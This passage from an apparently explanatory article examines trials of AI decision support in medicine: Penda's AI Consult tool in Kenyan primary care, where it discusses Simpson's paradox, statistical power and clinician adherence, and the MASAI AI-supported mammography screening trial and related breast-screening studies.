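| | 2025 study | 2026 trial |
|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis, rated from notes | 16% fewer errors | Odds of an appropriate diagnosis 1.74 times as high |
| Treatment, rated from notes | 13% fewer errors | Odds of an appropriate plan 1.71 times as high |
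| Patients | 3.8% / 4.3% not feeling better | 2.2% / 2.0% treatment failure |
| Median length of visit | 16.4 / 13.0 minutes | 11 / 11 minutes |
| Encouragement to use the tool | Coaching and feedback on each clinician's record | No added incentives |

Both studies found better notes but no clear difference in how patients fared. The trial did not reproduce the longer visits. The median visit lasted 11 minutes in both groups, although the distributions differed slightly (p = .031). The studies may have measured visits differently, and clinicians may have become quicker at handling the alerts.

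### Why the adjusted result favours the tool

In the trial's main result, which adjusted for the clinic and the clinical officer, the odds of treatment failure with AI Consult were 0.77 times the odds without it (95% confidence interval 0.55 to 1.08). The unadjusted odds ratio was 1.08.

Agweyu and colleagues do not explain the reversal. Judging by their patient numbers, a likely cause is that they randomised officers, not patients, so the two groups could be very unequal at a given clinic.

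| Clinic | Patients without the tool | Patients with the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Zimmerman | 401 | 1,088 |
| Kawangware | 24 | 329 |
| Pipeline | 585 | 90 |
| Umoja 1 | 723 | 310 |

If treatment failed more often at clinics like Zimmerman regardless of what the officers did, the group with the tool would have started at a disadvantage. An invented example with two clinics shows how such a disadvantage can reverse a result.

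| | Failures without the tool | Failures with the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Clinic A | 40 of 1,000 (4.0%) | 90 of 3,000 (3.0%) |
| Clinic B | 30 of 3,000 (1.0%) | 8 of 1,000 (0.8%) |
| Both | 70 of 4,000 (1.8%) | 98 of 4,000 (2.5%) |

Patients do better with the tool at both clinics but worse with it overall, because most patients assessed with the tool attend the clinic where failure is more common. Statisticians call this Simpson's paradox. The trial's model estimates a separate baseline risk for each clinic and each officer, so it largely compares patients within clinics. Adjusting for officers also limits the influence of a few busy officers whose patients did unusually well or badly.

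The adjusted figure is the better guide, but it does not establish a benefit, because its interval runs from 45% lower odds of failure to 8% higher. Agweyu and colleagues convert their results to a range from 13 fewer failures to one more per 1,000 patients.

They also report that the estimates favoured the tool at 14 of the 16 clinics. This is weaker support than it sounds, because their model pulls each clinic's estimate towards the overall average. Kawangware had only 24 patients in the comparison group, so its estimate could hardly be independent of the other clinics' results.

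The trial was too small to settle the question. It was designed to detect a halving of treatment failure, from 2% to 1%. Under the same assumptions about statistical power and clustering, detecting an odds ratio of 0.77 would take about 40,000 patients.

### Why fewer rated errors need not mean fewer bad outcomes

The evidence suggests that bad advice from the tool was not the explanation. The panel of family physicians reviewed 1,000 red alerts and rated 91.8% of them definitely or mostly safe and appropriate, and 4.2% unsafe or inappropriate to some degree. Because the panel reviewed only the alerts the tool gave, it did not measure how often the tool returned green when something was wrong.

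Clinical officers followed the alerts' advice fully in 19.5% of these cases, partly in 57.3% and not at all in 23.2%. The panel considered the officer's response justified in only 28.4%. As in the lung pathology study, clinicians seem to have lost more by not following good advice than by following bad advice.

Coaching might have helped clinicians resolve more of the tool's warnings. In the 2025 study, Penda told clinicians how often they left red alerts unresolved compared with their colleagues, and appointed experienced users to advise the others. At the start, 35–40% of visits in both groups ended with a red alert unresolved. The software logged alerts for the comparison group but did not show them. After Penda introduced coaching and a faster version of the tool, the share fell to 20% among users but stayed at about 40% in the comparison group.

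Better notes may also have changed treatment less than the ratings suggest. In the trial, officers prescribed antibiotics to 76% of patients with a fever of at least 38 °C when they had the tool and 79% when they did not. The panel judged antibiotic use correct for 42% of these patients with the tool and 46% without it. Both comparisons involve only 315 patients, so the trial could have missed a moderate difference. Officers with the tool spent about 15 US cents less per patient on antibiotics, more than the four cents the language model cost.

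Much of primary care deals with conditions that get better on their own, as Alastair Denniston, one of the trial's authors, points out in the University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial*. The 2025 study supports this. The raters found a treatment error in about half of visits, but only about one in 25 patients who responded was not feeling better a week later, so most of those errors can't have had an obvious effect by then.

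A rough calculation shows how a tool that reduces diagnostic errors can have only a small effect on patient outcomes. Suppose treatment fails for 1.5% of patients with a correct diagnosis and 3% of those with a wrong one. If a tool cuts diagnostic errors from 34.5% of visits to 29%, the overall failure rate falls from 2.02% to 1.94%. That is one fewer failure for every 1,200 patients, and a trial would need nearly 900,000 patients to detect the difference reliably, even without allowing for clustering.

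Other harms take longer to appear. Untreated high blood pressure may lead to a stroke ten years later, but the visit would count as a success in a 14-day trial. Hospital admissions and deaths would be more convincing outcomes than return visits for the same symptoms, but they are rare in primary care. They occurred in 14 patients with the tool and 17 without it, and the team estimates that detecting modest differences would take more than 100,000 patients.

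Some outcomes can improve when care gets worse. In the 2025 study, 12.3% of patients whose medicines a rater judged appropriate later sought care elsewhere, compared with 7.9% of those given inappropriate ones. Korom and colleagues suggest that patients judge a visit partly by whether they get the medicine they expected. If a tool persuades clinicians to withhold needless antibiotics, more patients may go to another clinic, and a researcher could mistake this for failed treatment.

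Earlier use of the tool may also have blurred the comparison between the groups. The trial began four days after the 2025 study ended, at the same chain. If the new random assignment ignored the old one, roughly half of the officers working without the tool had recently used it for weeks. Users seemed to learn from it. During the 2025 study, the share of their visits in which the tool's first response was red in at least one category fell from 45% to 35%, while the comparison group's share stayed at 45–50%. Former users in the trial's comparison group may therefore have been better clinicians than officers who had never used the tool.

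### MASAI: changing who reads which mammogram

MASAI, the Swedish trial of AI in breast screening, randomised 105,934 women and followed them long enough to count the cancers that screening had missed. Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues (2025) describe the design in *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening*. In the control group, two radiologists read every mammogram without AI. In the other group, AI software gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those scoring 1 to 9, and two read those scoring 10, about 7% of the total.

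Radiologists could see the risk score from the start, but they were supposed to turn on the software's marks only after reading the images themselves. They were also told to recall every woman in the riskiest 1% unless the finding was an obvious false alarm.

Gommers, Hernström and colleagues published the final results in The Lancet in January 2026, in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double*. An interval cancer is one that doctors diagnose after a clear screening result, before the next screening or within two years.

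| | With AI | Two radiologists, no AI |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Women recalled who did not have cancer | 772 | 765 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Reading volume fell by 44%, and screening found 76 more cancers with only seven more false positives. These results are much stronger evidence than a reader study could provide, because the women were attending real screening and the researchers counted cancers that nobody had seen at the time.

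The trial tested whether the interval cancer rate would be no more than 20% higher with AI. The ratio was 0.88 (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18), so the result only just met this limit. ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (2026) overstates the result by describing it as a 12% reduction in later diagnoses. There were 82 interval cancers with AI and 93 without, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = .41). The same is true of the difference in aggressive subtypes, with 43 cases with AI and 59 without.

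The higher sensitivity also needs careful interpretation. Two large randomised groups should contain about the same number of cancers, but doctors diagnosed 420 in the AI group, including interval cancers, and 355 in the other. Screening found 76 more cancers with AI, yet only 11 fewer were diagnosed during the following two years. Most of the additional cancers would therefore probably not have caused symptoms in that time.

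Some of the additional cancers found with AI may have been caught early enough to make treatment easier. Others might never have harmed the woman, although low-grade cancers confined to the milk ducts, the kind most likely to be harmless, were no more common with AI. Sensitivity rises either way, because every additional cancer counts as one that screening caught. If AI mainly finds cancers earlier, the AI group should have fewer cancers at later screening rounds.

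### Why triage differs from advice

In most of the studies described so far, a tool gives advice and researchers measure whether the reader's answer improves. MASAI also changed how many radiologists read each mammogram. A reader study of the software's advice could not have predicted the 44% reduction in reading workload, because that depends on which women's mammograms the software sends to one radiologist and what a second one would have found.

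Suppose 60 of 10,000 women have cancer, software puts 45 of those 60 in a high-risk group of 700 women, and a second radiologist catches an additional 10% of the cancers in any group. Reading the high-risk group a second time finds 4.5 more cancers, or one for every 156 readings, while reading the other 9,300 mammograms a second time finds 1.5 more, or one for every 6,200. A programme can therefore drop most of its second readings and miss very few additional cancers, even if the software doesn't improve radiologists' judgment.

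However, dropping second readings can't explain why MASAI found more cancers. The increase probably came from the information radiologists received, such as the scores, the marks and the instruction to recall the women at highest risk. The trial compared two workflows as a whole, so it can't separate these effects.

Hernström and colleagues deliberately used the scores to create context bias. They hoped radiologists would raise fewer false alarms when they knew a mammogram was low-risk and miss fewer cancers when they knew it was high-risk. But if a cancer gets a low score, the score could make the only radiologist who reads that mammogram more likely to miss it. The interval cancer results suggest that this did not happen often enough to outweigh the benefits.

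Other programmes have given the software different roles. The review *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* compares MASAI with two studies that were not randomised in the same way. In ScreenTrustCAD, also in Sweden, one radiologist and AI found 1.04 times as many cancers as two radiologists (95% confidence interval 1.00 to 1.09). In the Korean AI-STREAM study, a single radiologist read each mammogram and found 5.70 cancers per 1,000 women with the software's support and 5.01 without it. Of the three, AI-STREAM is the most like an ordinary reader study in which the software advises the clinician. The reviewers calculated a combined result but advised against using it, because the studies were designed to answer different questions.

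ScreenTrustCAD also hid the AI's results from the radiologists while they read, according to *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*. An examination with a high enough AI score went to a consensus meeting even if no radiologist had flagged it. Because the radiologists hadn't seen the AI's results, the software couldn't bias their initial readings, although it might still have influenced the people at the meeting.

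Results from routine screening are also encouraging, but the study designs are weaker. *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* reports that in Denmark, detection rose from 7.0 to 8.2 cancers per 1,000 women with AI, while false positives fell from 2.39% to 1.63%. In the German programme, radiologists found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.7 without it, at nearly the same recall rate. Neither comparison was randomised, so other differences between the women or the radiologists may account for some of the gain.

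The idea of replacing a reader with software predates current AI. *Single reading with computer-aided detection for screening mammography*, a randomised trial of the earlier software, concluded that one radiologist using it could be an alternative to two radiologists. The American studies addressed a different question, whether the software improves the performance of a radiologist who already works alone, and did not find that it does.

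### What a laboratory cannot reproduce

A test set with many cancers changes how radiologists behave as well as the share of alarms that are false. *ESR Essentials*, a set of recommendations from the European Society of Breast Imaging, cites a review in which AI clearly outperformed radiologists in reader studies, with an area under the ROC curve of 0.87 versus 0.81. When researchers compared the AI with the original readings of consecutive screening patients, it performed about as well as the radiologists. Radiologists may do worse in a laboratory than at work, or researchers may choose cases that are unusually hard for people. Either would make a tool look more useful than it is.

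Laboratory studies also leave out the practical problems of a working day. Penda tested AI Consult extensively before introducing it, but found out only by watching clinicians with patients that the tool was too slow when many people used it at once. Engineers then cut the average response time to under three seconds. Some clinicians typed their notes after sending the patient to the pharmacy, so warnings about prescriptions came too late. Even when a warning came earlier, a clinician who had already explained the treatment to the patient could find it awkward to change it, a problem that doesn't arise when judging written cases.

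Software also fails in ordinary use. In MASAI, the AI software did not analyse 342 examinations because of a technical failure, and those women received standard double reading. The trial still counted them in the AI group, which is right for estimating what a programme would gain from AI. A reader study that excludes failed cases, as the liver study did, estimates what the tool can do when it works.

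Clinicians may be more careful about accepting AI advice when their decisions affect patients. The MASAI radiologists recalled only 38.9% of the women in the highest-risk group, although their instructions were to recall them unless the alarm was obviously false. In the Rhode Island experiment, radiologists went along with more than 80% of the simulated false alarms. The tasks and the tools were very different, but it may have mattered that a needless recall in a laboratory can't lead to a biopsy. The MASAI radiologists also learned what had happened to the women they recalled, which could teach them when to overrule the software.

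This kind of learning takes time, so a study that lasts a few sessions can't show it. *Augmentation or erosion?* gives MASAI's interim detection rates, which covered the first 80,033 women. Subtracting the interim cancers from the final counts leaves roughly 94 with AI and 58 without it among the last 26,000 women, a much larger proportional gap than in the interim results. Hernström and colleagues suggest that radiologists had got used to the software and come to trust it more. That is plausible, but the change in the ratio is small enough to be due to chance.

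Penda's clinicians also needed time to benefit from AI Consult. In the first month, treatment errors were only 4.3% less common with the tool, a difference that could be due to chance. In the following seven weeks, they were 12.7% less common. Coaching began at the same time, so the improvement can't be attributed to experience alone.

Habituation can also work against a tool, when users get so used to it that it no longer has much effect. Several clinicians complained of too many alerts. The 10% of users who left the most red warnings unresolved got worse towards the end of the study, while most of their colleagues improved. A laboratory study with 10 or 20 cases per person would not detect either group's change.

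A practical disadvantage of trials in clinics is that newer software is available by the time the results are published. MASAI began recruiting in April 2021, and its main outcome, published almost five years later, is for a version of the program that dates from the start of the trial. The AI Consult trial was much quicker, but it tested GPT-4o, and far more capable models were available when its results appeared. Agweyu and colleagues therefore describe their results as a benchmark for one point in time, not a fixed estimate of what such tools can do.
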